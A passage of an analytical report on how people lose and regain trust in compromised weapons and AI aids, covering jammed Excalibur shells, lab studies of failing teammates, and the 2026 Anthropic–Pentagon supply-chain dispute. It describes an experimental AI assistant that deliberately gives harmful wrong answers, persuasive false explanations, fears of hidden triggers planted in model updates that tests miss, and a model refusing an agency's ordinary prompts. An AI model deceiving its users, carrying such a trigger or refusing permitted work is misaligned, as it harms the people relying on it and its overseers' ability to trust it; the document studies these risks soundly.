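The August figure is uncertain because Ukrainian forces fired far fewer shells late in the period, and nobody observed where many of them landed. If the researchers knew the results of only 50 shells that month, three of which hit, sampling error alone would put the true rate anywhere between about 2% and 16%. The unobserved shells could also have hit more or less often than the observed ones. Still, even 16% would be a steep fall from 55%.

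Ukrainian gunners had largely stopped using Excalibur by the time the United States ended deliveries, according to Sun Journal. Ukrainska Pravda's *Russian electronic warfare jams some US weapons in Ukraine* (2024), published in May, says that Washington ended deliveries about six months earlier (late 2023), after Ukraine reported the problem.

At least one unit apparently stopped using the shells much earlier. An artillery commander in the 45th Brigade, which was fighting in the Donetsk region, said his unit had not used them since early 2023 because they were ineffective. At that time, about half the shells in the study were still hitting their targets. He may have misremembered the date, or the jamming may have been much heavier where he was. If the jamming was heavier, his unit was right to stop using the shells despite the overall hit rate.

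A crew that can see where its shells land can detect a fall in hit rate from 55% to 6% after a few shots. Five misses in a row would happen only about 2% of the time at the higher rate, but 73% of the time at the lower one. Five observed misses are therefore strong evidence that something has gone wrong, although the cause could be wrong coordinates as easily as jamming. If observers see only half the shells land, the crew will need to fire about ten to get the same evidence.

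### When a working shell is no longer worth firing

Giving up a guided shell can make sense even while it is still more accurate than an ordinary one. Suppose, for illustration, that a guided shell costs as much as ten ordinary shells, and that one ordinary shell in 50 hits a small target.

| | Hit rate | Shells needed for one hit | Cost of one hit, in ordinary shells |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary shell | 2% | 50 | 50 |
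| Guided shell, as in January 2023 | 55% | 1.8 | 18 |
| Guided shell at break-even | 20% | 5 | 50 |
| Guided shell, as in August 2023 | 6% | 17 | 167 |

On these assumptions, crews should switch to ordinary shells once the guided shell's hit rate drops below 20%. As with the limit for a suspect targeting aid, when to switch depends on what else is available. A crew that needs a quick hit before the enemy fires back might keep using guided shells below that rate, because it has no time to fire 50 ordinary ones. If the target is near an occupied building, the crew might use neither kind of shell.

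According to Global Conflict Hub (2024), a blog that retold the Washington Post's story, the Ukrainian assessments found that the technology "in existing versions has lost its potential", at least until the Pentagon and the manufacturers dealt with the problem. The war had also ended Excalibur's reputation for "one shot, one target". Lee and See would say this loss of confidence has high specificity, because it applies to particular versions of one weapon under particular conditions and leaves open the possibility of a return.

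A senior US official told the Washington Post that the Pentagon, as a supplier, had also expected Russian electronic warfare to defeat some precision weapons. When a weapon fails in conditions where people expected it to fail, they have less reason to doubt their other equipment.

### Fixes for bombs and rockets

Excalibur was one of several weapons that lost accuracy. The New York Times reported that the Ukrainian studies also covered the Ground Launched Small Diameter Bomb, a glide bomb launched by rocket. Ukrainska Pravda adds HIMARS, the truck-mounted launcher that fires GPS-guided GMLRS rockets. Its summary mentions HIMARS alongside Excalibur when it says that Ukraine stopped using some American weapons, but it gives a hit rate only for the Excalibur shells, so it is poor evidence that crews stopped using the rockets too.

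Manufacturers supplied fixes for JDAMs, air-dropped bombs that also steer by GPS, according to Global Conflict Hub. The same interference therefore ended deliveries of one weapon and led to repairs for another. The supply of fixes does not establish that the bombs became accurate again or that pilots trusted them. Destroying the jammers was another remedy, and it required no change to the weapons. Ukrainian forces attacked fixed jamming equipment, particularly in Crimea.

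A repair of this kind is much easier to test than the removal of a hidden trigger from an AI model. If a fix did nothing and the hit rate stayed at 6%, a crew would get three or more hits in only about one of every 500 five-shot tests. A few hits under jamming are therefore good evidence that the fix works, and crews can get that evidence without relying on the manufacturer.

The test result would not stay valid indefinitely, however. Excalibur had worked well until the Russians adapted, and they could adapt to a repaired weapon too. The repaired weapon might also hit its target on one front and miss on another where the jamming was stronger. Crews would have to keep checking their results after every update and move.

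### Loss of confidence, or a sound response?

Stronger evidence of a harmful loss of confidence would be people abandoning equipment that still worked better than the alternative, avoiding it after a successful repair, or starting to doubt similar equipment that the attack had not affected. A drop in use alone is not enough to show such a loss.

| | Natanz | Excalibur |
|---|---|---|
| How quickly people noticed | Failures began in 2008 and the worm became public in mid-2010; it is unclear when Iran first knew | Within months; one unit says it stopped in early 2023 |
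| Who decided to stop | Unclear; Iran gave no reason for halting the plant in November 2010 | Gun crews first, then the US government, which ended deliveries |
| What could replace the equipment | Reportedly, people in the hall for the displays; new centrifuges for the broken ones | Ordinary shells from the same howitzers |
| What happened after a fix | Enrichment resumed, though outsiders could not confirm that the worm was gone | The Ukrainian assessments made a return depend on a fix |

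By these tests, the Ukrainian gunners mostly responded soundly. They used the shell less as it missed more often, and they had something else to fire. The 2023 figures cannot show whether they would have trusted a repaired version, which would be the better test of lasting damage to confidence.

Natanz offers slightly more support for the idea that doubt spreads. Staff shut down or removed machines that appeared to work, and managers reportedly punished people for faults they didn't cause. But most of this happened before Iran identified the worm. Uncertainty about the cause seems to have done more damage than discovering the compromise, which led to one short halt.

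The Ukrainian assessment came faster largely because it rested on direct observation of where shells landed. At Natanz, operators monitored the machines mainly through readings that the worm had falsified, until broken centrifuges contradicted those readings.

An AI targeting system could leave its users in a worse position than either group. When jamming makes a shell miss, an observer with a drone can see the miss. But a missile aimed at a falsely labeled building hits the place planners chose, so the video shows a success. The error can be discovered only if someone finds out what was in the building, and nobody did so after many of the strikes in Gaza.

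## Experiments with failing and compromised AI teammates

Ukrainian gunners could watch a type of guided shell get worse over a few months, but there is little record of how their trust in it changed. In a laboratory, researchers can make an AI system fail at chosen moments, ask people after each task how much they trust it, and count how often they follow its advice. A few researchers have given people an assistant that misleads them on purpose.

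### How trust changes with experience

Guo and Yang (2020), in *Modeling and Predicting Trust Dynamics in Human-Robot Teaming*, built a simple model from three earlier findings. A person's trust depends heavily on how much they trusted the machine a moment ago, failures usually affect trust more than successes do, and trust settles down as experience grows. In the model,

trust = *a* / (*a* + *b*)

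Each success adds a fixed amount to *a*, and each failure adds a fixed amount to *b*. The starting values of *a* and *b* represent the person's attitude before seeing the machine work. The two starting values and the two fixed amounts vary from person to person.

Suppose *a* and *b* both start at 1, so that trust starts at 0.5, and suppose a success adds 1 to *a* while a failure adds 3 to *b*. These weights are invented, not measured. Ten successes raise trust to 11/12, or 0.92. One failure then cuts it to 11/15, or 0.73, and it takes 33 further successes to bring it back to 0.92. The same weights give different results for machines with longer records:

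| Successes before the first failure | Trust just before it | Trust just after it | Further successes needed to return | Failures in a row that push trust below 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.92 | 0.73 | 33 | 4 |
| 30 | 0.97 | 0.89 | 93 | 11 |
| 100 | 0.99 | 0.96 | 303 | 34 |

In this model, each failure lowers trust less when the system has a long good record, so trust falls gradually rather than all at once. Someone whose trust followed the model would still half-trust a well-proven system after 33 wrong answers in a row.

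The model behaves this way because it assumes that the aid's reliability never changes, so a success from last year counts as much as one from this morning. Guo and Yang list this assumption among the model's limitations. An operator who thinks an enemy may have altered the aid should give its old record less weight, and could be right to stop following it after only two anomalies, as the earlier calculation of a stopping threshold showed.

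With the invented weights, the model also predicts that trust in a machine that is right 90% of the time will settle at 0.75, because each failure counts three times as much as a success. It would settle at 0.9 only if successes and failures counted equally.

Guo and Yang tested the model on data from 39 people who each did 100 trials with four simulated drones. Participants steered the drones while watching for threats in the drones' images, helped by alerts that were right 70%, 80% or 90% of the time. They reported their trust after every trial. The model's predictions were typically off by about 0.07 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.10 and 0.14 for two older models.

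Failures affected most participants' trust more than successes did, but some people did not fit the model. One group's trust swung widely from trial to trial. Four participants almost always reported very low trust, however well the drones performed. In a unit with many people like these four, a compromise would reduce trust little because it would already be low.

### An assistant that turned against its team

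Musaffar, Gokhale and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Lie*, studied a case in which the machine's behaviour changes. They recruited 75 university students, in 25 teams of three, to answer 25 trivia questions with an AI assistant. In each round the students first answered alone, then saw the assistant's answer, talked it over, and divided points among themselves and the assistant. Points given to a student or assistant with the right answer counted towards the team's score, so a team did best by working out whose answer to trust. At the end of each round the students learned the correct answer.

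For the first 10 rounds, the assistant was honest and right 75% of the time. In the remaining 15, it gave wrong answers when they were likely to hurt the team most. The students did not know about the change.

The 13 teams that faced the stronger of two versions of the adversary scored clearly worse than they had in the honest rounds. The 12 teams that faced the weaker version also scored worse, but that drop could have been chance (*p* = 0.12). As the errors mounted, teams put fewer points on the assistant's answers. Musaffar and colleagues write that teams "quickly" learned to distrust the assistant, but also that they learned too late, after significant harm. Both can be true because a few well-timed wrong answers do a lot of damage in 15 rounds.

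The study had no control group without an adversary, so it compares each team only with its own earlier rounds. Students might have done worse in later rounds because they were tired or bored. But that would not easily explain why the stronger adversary did significantly more damage than the weaker one, since both sets of teams played equally long.

The points are also an imperfect measure of trust in the assistant. Musaffar and colleagues counted all the points placed on the answer it chose, including those given to any student who had chosen the same answer. The decline they report is also an average, so it would look gradual even if each team had abandoned the assistant suddenly, but in a different round. The study is therefore better evidence that distrust came late than that it came gradually.

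Even when teams trusted the assistant less, they did not learn to give more weight to their best player or less to their worst. This would matter in a targeting cell, because setting aside a corrupted aid helps only if people turn to something better. An analyst who stops believing the software may instead follow the most senior person in the room.

Fan and colleagues argued that visible attacks become less effective because people stop relying on the AI. The students did begin to rely less on the AI, but the stronger adversary still lowered their scores over the 15 rounds as a whole.

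Musaffar and colleagues also adapted Guo and Yang's model to teams. In the 2025 version of the paper, the adapted model predicted how students would divide their points less accurately than assuming everyone gets an equal share. The abstract of *Learning to Lie* for ICLR 2026, a machine-learning conference, reports that this psychological model performed nearly as well as the best model. It seems to be better at describing the general direction of trust than the choices of a particular team.

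The researchers also gave four language models the teams' records and chat logs and asked them to divide the points. The models scored about as well as the students and, like them, did worse in the adversarial rounds. Adding a second AI to monitor the first therefore does not guarantee protection.

### Convincing reasons for wrong answers

The students learned the right answer within minutes, whereas an analyst may never find out what was in a building. The experiment in *When AI Persuades* (Fan, Zhang and Yuan, 2026) comes closer to the analyst's position. Its 205 participants, from a US university and an online marketplace for small jobs, each saw 40 questions on subjects such as medicine, law and mathematics, along with an AI's answer and explanation for each. Ten answers were correct, and the other 30 were wrong but had explanations written to sound convincing. Participants rated their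 trust in each answer from 1 to 7 and said what they based the rating on. The published procedure does not include telling them which answers were wrong.

Participants gave wrong answers an average of 4.53 and correct ones 4.59, a difference that could easily be chance. But those averages cover only the ratings that people based on the explanation, about 65% of the total. Across all ratings, correct answers scored roughly 0.37 points higher. When people relied on their own knowledge, the gap was much wider:

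| Ratings included | Average trust in correct answers | Average trust in wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| Participant relied on the explanation | 4.59 | 4.53 |
| Participant relied on prior knowledge | 5.76 | 4.47 |
| Easy questions | 4.98 | 3.69 |

People caught some of the errors, but mostly on topics they already knew something about. On the hardest questions, they trusted wrong answers slightly more than right ones. The most convincing false explanations read like ordinary expert writing, much as the false report about the Chinese ship looked like any other intelligence report.

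The average trust rating fell only slightly over the session, from about 4.9 to 4.5, although three in four answers were wrong. Most participants reported the same general trust in AI before and after the session. About as many moved from "neutral" to "somewhat trust" (10.9%) as moved the other way (10.1%).

Participants rated the next answer 4.1 on average after detecting one wrong answer and about 2 after detecting ten in a row, but this difference doesn't establish that the detections caused distrust. The study counted a wrong answer as detected whenever the participant rated it 3 or lower, so anyone with ten detections in a row was probably distrustful from the start.

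Participants only rated answers and did not give their own, so the experiment measured trust, not accuracy or reliance. It also differs from the trivia game in too many ways for a clean comparison. Still, the contrast between the two fits Guo and Yang's model, in which a failure lowers trust only if the person learns of it. This suggests that a compromised targeting aid could keep its users' trust for a long time if nobody checked the strikes afterward.

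### Drone and vehicle operators

*Human-AI Teaming Under Deception* (Baker, Hinton and colleagues, 2025) used a task closer to targeting. The research team included a researcher from the UK defence ministry's laboratory. Seventeen people wore virtual-reality headsets showing a drone's view and had 2.5 seconds to decide whether each object on the ground was a target. A frame around the object turned red if the AI judged it a target and blue if not. Participants knew the AI could be wrong.

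In simulated night conditions, the average participant was right about 84% of the time overall but only 43.5% of the time when the AI's cue was wrong, which is worse than guessing. Even when participants were very sure of their answer, they were right only about 58% of the time if the cue was wrong.

Adding people made no difference, because the same cue misled them all. A majority vote of eight people was right 99% of the time after a correct cue and 42.6% of the time after a wrong one. The researchers simulated these teams by combining the answers of people who had worked alone. Teammates who could talk to each other might have caught more errors or reassured each other that the machine was right.

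The researchers call the wrong cues "deception", but judging by their figures, only about one cue in six was wrong. Someone who always copied the cue would have been right about 84% of the time, as often as the average participant. The experiment is good evidence of automation bias under time pressure but weaker evidence about compromise, because the participants worked with a fairly reliable aid that was never compromised.

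Baker and colleagues also recorded brain activity. Signals from the visual areas differed between targets and other objects, even in people who then followed a wrong cue. When the researchers weighted each vote by these recordings instead of counting all votes equally, the simulated teams of eight were right 68.3% of the time after a wrong cue. Nobody has yet tried this with a team working in real time.

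In other experiments, participants had some reason to think about an enemy. In *Operator Suspicion and Human-Machine Team Performance under Mission Scenarios* (Gay, Horowitz and colleagues, 2019), 32 Air Force officers were in charge of a simulated unmanned ground vehicle for eight missions. An automated aid called Sentinel was supposed to warn them of cyberattacks, but it sometimes missed an attack or raised a false alarm.

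| | Attack without an alert | Alert without an attack |
|---|---|---|
| Effect on suspicion | Officers became more suspicious and looked for more information | An alert alone did not raise suspicion |
| Quality of responses | 17.2% less desirable; 21.9% over-reliant | 95.3% highly desirable |

The percentages are consistent with 64 responses in each column, or two missions of each type per officer. If so, officers relied too much on Sentinel in 14 of the 64 cases where it had missed an attack, and they handled 61 of the 64 false alarms well.

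More suspicious officers performed worse overall, but suspicion may not have been the cause. Real attacks made officers suspicious and also made the missions harder, so suspicion and poor performance would occur together even if suspicion helped. The performance measure also included speed, and an officer who stops to check will be slower.

The effect on speed is uncertain. According to the journal article, officers took longer to respond when an attack came without an alert. But the summary of Gay's dissertation, *Operator Suspicion and Detection/Response to Cyber-Attacks on Unmanned Systems*, reports a negative correlation between suspicion and response time, which taken literally means that officers who were more suspicious responded faster.

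The dissertation is clearer about alerts, which did not create suspicion by themselves but could prompt officers to search more widely for information. What they found could then make them suspicious. If targeting staff react in the same way, a warning about tampering will affect them less than what they find when they investigate.

*Human-Machine Team (HMT) Concepts for Resilient Autonomous Systems* (2020) studied how drone pilots chose to recover from a cyberattack during a simulated surveillance mission. Better fixes took more of the mission's time. The University of Virginia ran the project for the Systems Engineering Research Center, which does research for the Pentagon. The researchers expected a pilot with Sentinel to choose better fixes than either could alone. They treated the choice as a matter of judgement because attacks are too rare and varied for pilots to learn a set procedure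 for each.

Failures are also easier to handle when they are obvious. *An Empirical Exploration of Resilience in Human-Autonomy Teams* compared how well teams photographing targets from a remotely piloted aircraft coped with failures of ordinary automation and failures of an autonomous teammate. They coped better with the automation failures. This may be because people took longer to recognise the teammate's odd behaviour as a fault, or because they trusted it too much. A saboteur who wanted to stay hidden would try to cause failures like the teammate's.

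### Does distrust spread to other machines?

An enemy who corrupts one system may also damage confidence in systems that still work. Earlier laboratory studies had found that errors by one aid lowered people's trust in reliable aids beside it. In *Application of a System-Wide Trust Strategy when Supervising Multiple Autonomous Agents*, Walliser, de Visser and Shaw (2016) described this as a tendency to trust or distrust a system as a whole rather than judge each part separately.

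Joseph Lyons of the Air Force Research Laboratory and his colleagues looked for the effect in professionals, as Dolan reported in *Study on fighter pilots and drone swarms sheds light on the dynamics* (2024). Thirteen experienced fighter pilots in a realistic cockpit simulator supervised four drones at a time, watching for errors and choosing one drone to strike a ground target. In four of the six scenarios, one drone was unreliable.

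The faulty drone did not significantly lower the pilots' trust in the other three, but it did increase the pilots' mental workload. Giving the drones different names and apparently different capabilities did not clearly change how pilots judged them.

A study of 13 people could miss a moderate effect, and Lyons himself warned against relying on it alone. The pilots also had a reason to tell the drones apart, since they had to pick one for the strike. A commander who hears only that "the drones" have failed has less reason or opportunity to tell them apart.

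When one drone fails, whether a pilot should also distrust the others depends on the cause. A bent antenna on one drone is little reason to distrust the other three, but tampering with software that all four share could affect them all. Suppose a sound drone errs 5% of the time and a compromised one 50%. If a pilot sees one drone fail and thinks there is a one-in-five chance that tampering with the shared software was the cause, the expected error rate of the others rises from 5% to 14%. The pilots in the simulator had no reason to suspect tampering, so trusting the other three was sensible, but the same judgement could be a mistake after a cyberattack.

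### Apologies, denials and explanations

Other researchers have studied what a machine can say to restore trust after it fails. In *Three Strikes and You Are Out!* (Esterwood and Robert, 2023), people worked with a robot that made repeated mistakes and followed each one with an apology, a denial, an explanation or a promise to do better. None of these fully restored people's view of the robot as trustworthy. Denials worked worst, and the other three ended up about equally effective.

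Guo and Yang's model would produce much the same pattern without any messages. With the invented weights, trust is 0.92 after ten successes. If a failure follows every ten successes, trust recovers only to 0.84 before the second failure and 0.82 before the third.

The robot in this experiment kept making mistakes after it apologised, so it was right that people's trust did not fully recover. A better test would compare a robot that improves after its apology with one that does not, and see whether people trust the improved one more. In the camouflage experiments by Dzindolet and colleagues, explaining why an aid might err increased reliance on it, whether or not that reliance was warranted.

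Schelble and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Ethical AI*, studied how unethical actions by an autonomous teammate affect trust. Forty teams, each made up of two people and an autonomous teammate, carried out three simulated missions. In some teams, the autonomous teammate took an unethical action in each mission and then sent an apology or a denial. People in those teams trusted the autonomous teammate and their team as a whole less than people in the other teams did. Neither the apology nor the denial restored trust. The unethical actions did not lower the teams' scores, so the loss of trust was due to the actions themselves rather than poor performance.

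That is closer to sabotage than an ordinary mistake is, because it raises doubts about the machine's purpose. But the likeness is limited, because in these experiments the apology came from the same machine that had failed. An enemy who controls a targeting aid may also control its messages, and the explanations in *When AI Persuades* show how convincing a false message can be. Operators should give such an apology no weight. An explanation from engineers who have examined the system would be worth more, but neither study tested one.

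### From honest mistakes to sabotage

While a compromise remains hidden, people will probably react much as they do in experiments on ordinary errors. Those experiments suggest that operators will keep following the system for some time, especially if they are rushed or do not learn which outputs were wrong. The results from the trivia teams also show that well-chosen errors can do harm before people adjust.

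Once operators know about the sabotage, the comparison becomes much weaker, because they have reason to doubt that the old record still applies. In Guo and Yang's model, if an operator has seen 100 successes and then discards that record, trust drops from 0.99 to its starting value of 0.5 without the operator seeing any failures, which is roughly how an instant loss of confidence would look.

Trust could then also recover quickly. If the operator accepts that engineers have in effect supplied a new system, ten successes bring trust back to 0.92, compared with 33 after an ordinary failure with only ten successes on record. This would not apply if the operator suspected that a hidden trigger remained.

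Gay and colleagues' study of officers provides the best available evidence on how military staff respond to a warning of attack. An alert alone did not make the officers suspicious, and they responded well to nearly all the false alarms. This suggests that a hint of tampering does not always destroy confidence. But the officers could check their own vehicle for other signs of an attack. An analyst officially notified that an enemy had corrupted a classifier months ago would have much less to check.

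None of these experiments gave two groups the same errors and told only one group that an enemy was responsible. Such a comparison would show how much knowing about sabotage adds to the effect of the errors. A US Army-funded project that began in 2025 is studying how people respond to compromised AI teammates, but no results appear to be public yet.

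## Losing confidence in the supplier: Anthropic and the Pentagon, Palantir and NATO

People can also lose confidence in a system that works well and that nobody has attacked, because they fear what its supplier might do. In 2026 the Pentagon declared the American company Anthropic a security risk while US forces were still using its Claude models in a war. Some European governments had similar doubts about Palantir's Maven, partly because of their tensions with Washington.

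### Two limits on Claude

Judge Rita Lin's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, August 2026) contains much of the public record of Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon. US defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024, and Anthropic had received a top-secret clearance after 18 months of vetting. In autumn 2025 the Pentagon told the company to drop its restrictions and allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of them but kept two, which barred lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans.

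Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argued that Claude was not yet reliable enough for autonomous warfare, given the possible consequences of a mistake. The company also believed that AI made possible kinds of surveillance that existing law was not written to address. Amodei offered several times to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

The Pentagon's main objection was to a company interfering in military command. A senior official said the military would not let a vendor "insert itself into the chain of command" by restricting lawful use of a critical capability, as Gold reported in *Anthropic says the Pentagon's supply chain risk label will have less business* (2026). On this view, the law and elected leaders already decide what soldiers may do, and a company should not add its own rules.

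On 24 February Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth met Anthropic's leaders. He praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and raised no doubts about the models' security, according to an Anthropic executive whose account the government did not dispute. But he gave the company three days to accept the Pentagon's terms. If it refused, he would declare it a supply-chain risk, or might use a law that lets the government compel companies to provide what national security requires.

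After Anthropic refused, President Trump ordered every federal agency on 27 February to stop using its products and gave the Pentagon six months to phase them out. Hegseth announced the same day that Anthropic was a supply-chain risk and that no military contractor could do business with it. The formal designation followed on 3 March.

### Was sabotage a reasonable fear?

Emil Michael, the Pentagon official who had been negotiating with Anthropic, gave the government's reasons in a four-page memo and in later declarations to the court.

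| Michael's concern | Anthropic's reply | What remains uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic could disable or alter Claude during an operation | The company cannot reach a model once the military has installed it, and the model does not change by itself | Little, since the government later said this was not its true concern |
| A new version could contain hidden sabotage | The Pentagon and its contractors test each version before use | Whether tests would find a well-hidden trigger |
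| Anthropic wanted a say in operations | Amodei said the Pentagon, not companies, makes military decisions | Whether Anthropic proposed, as Michael says, that the Pentagon call it in real time for exceptions |
| An Anthropic executive questioned the use of Claude in an operation | Amodei told the Pentagon that the company had no objection | What the executive asked, and why |

The fear of a poisoned update is harder to dismiss than the fear of a remote shutdown. Anthropic knows how to shape Claude's behavior through training, and its leaders object to some uses that the government considers lawful. Each update replaces the whole model, which gives the company a new opportunity to add a hidden trigger that ordinary tests can miss.

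Restrictions can also cause trouble unintentionally. In 2025 the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention was using the commercial version of Claude, which refused some of its prompts. Anthropic worked with the agency to fix this, and nothing in the court record suggests malice. But a refusal at a critical moment in a military operation could do serious harm.

Anthropic's best answer is that any maker of a large model could plant a trigger. The government conceded that Claude was technically no riskier than other models of its kind. It distrusted Anthropic because of the company's public criticism, its contract terms and one executive's question. A company planning secret sabotage would have had good reason to accept the Pentagon's terms and keep quiet. Anthropic also told the Pentagon openly what it thought Claude could not do reliably, and users need that information to judge how much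 to trust the model.

The government's negotiations with Anthropic cast some doubt on its fear that the company might secretly alter Claude. On 4 March, the day after the formal designation, Michael wrote to Amodei about a new contract: "I think we are very close here." Government lawyers later argued that Anthropic might secretly alter Claude whatever the contract allowed, in which case a new contract would not have protected the government.

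They also told the court that the designation would not stop a contractor from using Claude to write software for a national security system, according to *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk "Designation"*. The Pentagon could forbid this separately, but code written by a model that might be sabotaged seems an obvious concern.

The Pentagon could stop using Claude without proving that Anthropic would tamper with it. Even a small chance of sabotage can justify changing suppliers if a good alternative exists and the possible harm is large. That reasoning does not justify telling contractors to end unrelated business with Anthropic, and the government conceded that Hegseth had no legal authority to do so.

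### Two courts reach different answers

Lin ruled that the government had punished Anthropic for its speech, and that the law Hegseth cited applies to covert sabotage, not to a supplier openly insisting on contract terms. She had suspended the government-wide ban in March, and her August ruling ended it. The Pentagon remained free to choose another supplier. Thayer (2026) objected in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* that Lin gave too little weight to the uncertainty a supplier creates when it reserves control over lawful military uses.

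The Pentagon's own ban survived because Hegseth had also designated Anthropic under a second law. Anthropic (2026) challenged that designation in a separate case in Washington, but an appeals court upheld it on 25 September by two votes to one. The majority found that the Pentagon "reasonably feared" Anthropic might manipulate Claude's design, according to the Associated Press' *Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic a Supply Chain Risk* (2026). The two judges accepted that the company might have "noble intentions" but held that the designation did not require a bad motive.

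Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. She read the law as aimed at suppliers that might sabotage or manipulate a product, and its history as concerned with hostile states, as Constantin reported in *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case* (2026). In her view, a contractor that openly enforces its own terms did not fit that description.

The appeals court majority relied partly on Anthropic's admission that it builds restrictions into Claude. But Lin found that the limits on military use were purely contractual and that Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing them. Both can be right, because training affects what Claude refuses in general, while the contract covers particular uses. The appeals court decided that the Pentagon's fear was reasonable, which is much weaker than finding that Anthropic was likely to sabotage anything.

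Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case in October. The government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). The court does not appear to have ruled by early December, so the Pentagon's ban still stands.

Michael said on 20 November that Anthropic was "definitely" still a risk, according to Freedom Bunker's *"Definitely" A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). He complained that Anthropic's terms barred battlefield management and weapons development. Those restrictions are broader than the two limits in Lin's account, though Michael may have meant earlier terms.

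### Seven months to replace a distrusted model

US forces used Claude inside Maven, their targeting software. The Pentagon kept using Anthropic's models in the Iran war after the talks collapsed. US forces had reportedly also used Claude in the January operation that captured Venezuela's leader, Nicolás Maduro, according to Adevărul's *Conflictul dintre Pentagon și compania care dezvoltă Claude*.

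Officials relied on Claude in wartime after calling its maker, Anthropic, an "unacceptable national security threat". They may have had no replacement ready, so their reliance on it doesn't necessarily mean the fear was false.

On 5 March the Pentagon's chief information officer gave its organisations 180 days, until 1 September, to remove Anthropic's products from all their systems. In September Michael said about 90% of the classified AI work had moved off Anthropic's products and he expected the rest to follow by the end of the month. Vincent reported in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (2026) that officials also described early deployments of advanced models tuned for military use.

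Before the military uses a new version of Claude, the Pentagon and its cloud providers test its security, give it realistic prompts, and compare its answers with earlier results and with people's answers. A replacement from another company presumably needs at least as much testing. Trade associations told Lin that contractors also had to re-engineer products that contained Claude. Maven's operators would then have had to learn where the new model fails, because their experience with Claude might be a poor guide.

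Some civilian agencies dropped Claude much faster. The government's personnel office blocked it immediately, and the Treasury removed it within about a week. Their speed suggests that a general office tool is much easier to abandon than a model built into classified military systems. It is not evidence that their staff had lost confidence in Claude, because the agencies were following the president's order.

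The label also led more than 100 business customers to contact Anthropic and express fear, confusion or doubt about the company. Many may have been more afraid of angering the government than of anything Claude might do.

In Lee and See's terms, officials doubted the supplier's purpose while continuing to value the model's performance. Their public position changed within days, but reliance on Claude took about seven months to wind down. Even the sudden change may not have reflected a real loss of trust, because if Lin was right about the motive, officials claimed distrust to punish a critic.

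### Could anyone switch off NATO's Maven?

NATO acquired Maven for its main military headquarters in March 2025 after a procurement of only six months, according to The Vanguard USA's *Palantir says NATO battlefield AI has no kill switch* (2026). Germany and France have not adopted it for their own forces. In April 2026, the head of Germany's cyber command, Vice Admiral Thomas Daum, ruled out buying it, according to TVN24's *Obawy o system NATO. Producent zapewnia*. He considered it unacceptable for industry staff to see national military data.

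Palantir tried to reassure its customers in October. Louis Mosley, who runs its British and European business, told Reuters that "there are no kill switches" and that neither Palantir nor the US government could turn the system off remotely. He said that customers decide whether Palantir staff help to run it, and that any who do are citizens of the customer's country and hold the necessary clearance.

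If Mosley is right, a customer could keep using Maven even after falling out with Palantir or Washington. His assurance only partly answers Daum, who objected to outsiders seeing the data. A German employee of Palantir with a security clearance would still be industry staff. Daum's objection would be much weaker if German soldiers could run and maintain the software on their own.

Events in Ukraine had made the question more urgent. Starshield is a military service that uses the satellites of SpaceX's Starlink network. Ukraine reported that its terminals had stopped working on fast-moving platforms, which made it harder to stop Russian attacks with interceptor drones. Those involved gave conflicting explanations:

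- Ukrainian and European officials suspected a political motive, because the limits appeared after Trump had demanded that Ukraine stop attacking Russian refineries.
- Elon Musk, the head of SpaceX, wrote that the US government owns and controls Starshield, and that the military and ultimately the president decide on any limits.
- Trump replied, "it wasn't me, and I don't think it was Elon."
- Musk said on 24 October that SpaceX had throttled Starlink in Ukraine, while Kyiv reported that speeds had returned to normal.

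Musk's two statements may refer to different services, since one concerned Starshield and the other Starlink. The timing fits a political motive but does not prove one. European planners had reason to worry whichever account was true, because none of them rules out that someone outside Ukraine could restrict a service its forces needed in combat.

The episode is weaker evidence about Maven, because a satellite service depends on its operator at every moment, whereas software on a customer's own computers may not. In June, developers in India also lost access to two Anthropic models overnight when the US government ordered the company to suspend them, but a government would find it much harder to withdraw a copy already running on someone else's machines.

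### What could settle the doubts

Buyers who fear a supplier can ask for several kinds of protection, but each leaves something unproved.

| Protection | What it can establish | What it leaves unproved |
|---|---|---|
| Local control | The system works with outside connections cut | That the next update is safe, or that the system will stay useful without updates |
| Code inspection | Reviewers found no command that shuts the program down or sends data out | That they missed nothing, or that an AI model inside it has no hidden trigger |
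| Contract terms | What the supplier has promised and what a court might enforce | That the supplier will keep its word in a crisis, or that its government will let it |
| A second supplier | The user can switch if the first one refuses or fails | That the second is more trustworthy or has fewer restrictions |

NATO could easily test Mosley's claim in part by disconnecting Maven from outside networks, sending away any Palantir staff and running a month-long exercise. If Maven kept working, that would be better evidence than an interview, although it could not rule out a shutdown timed for later. The Pentagon already had this kind of control over Claude, which addressed the fear of a remote shutdown but not of a poisoned update.

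Inspection works better for ordinary code than for AI models. An engineer can read an instruction that disables a program, but a model consists largely of numbers that nobody can read in the same way. The Pentagon could therefore reasonably argue that testing would not have settled its doubts about Claude, though it would have the same difficulty with a replacement from another company.

Contracts are most useful when a supplier openly refuses to cooperate. A presidential memo in June barred suppliers from disabling, degrading or modifying a model that troops depend on without the government's approval. The risk of punishment might deter a supplier from breaking this rule openly, but it is unlikely to stop one that plans secret sabotage. European buyers have an additional problem, because a contract with Palantir does not bind the US government. Hegseth's threat to compel Anthropic to provide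 its services suggests that Washington might override a supplier's wishes.

A second supplier may have restrictions of its own. OpenAI says its Pentagon contracts prohibit mass domestic surveillance and the use of its technology to direct autonomous weapons, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Pentagon Hand Caroline Zier Now Leads OpenAI's Limits on Military Artificial Intelligence* (2026). The Pentagon may find OpenAI's wording or attitude more acceptable, but these limits make it harder to argue that such terms are in themselves a security risk.

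For Europeans, the second supplier's nationality matters as well. Suppose a European force thinks each of two suppliers has a 5% chance of cutting it off in a given year. If the two risks are independent, the chance of losing both is 0.25%. But if four of those five percentage points come from a possible US order that would affect every American company, the chance of losing two American suppliers is about 4%. Choosing a European company as the second supplier would make losing both much less likely, provided its software was already installed and users were trained on it. The Pentagon needed about seven months to replace Claude, and a force that lost its targeting software during a war might not have that long.

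## Measures to keep or restore warranted trust

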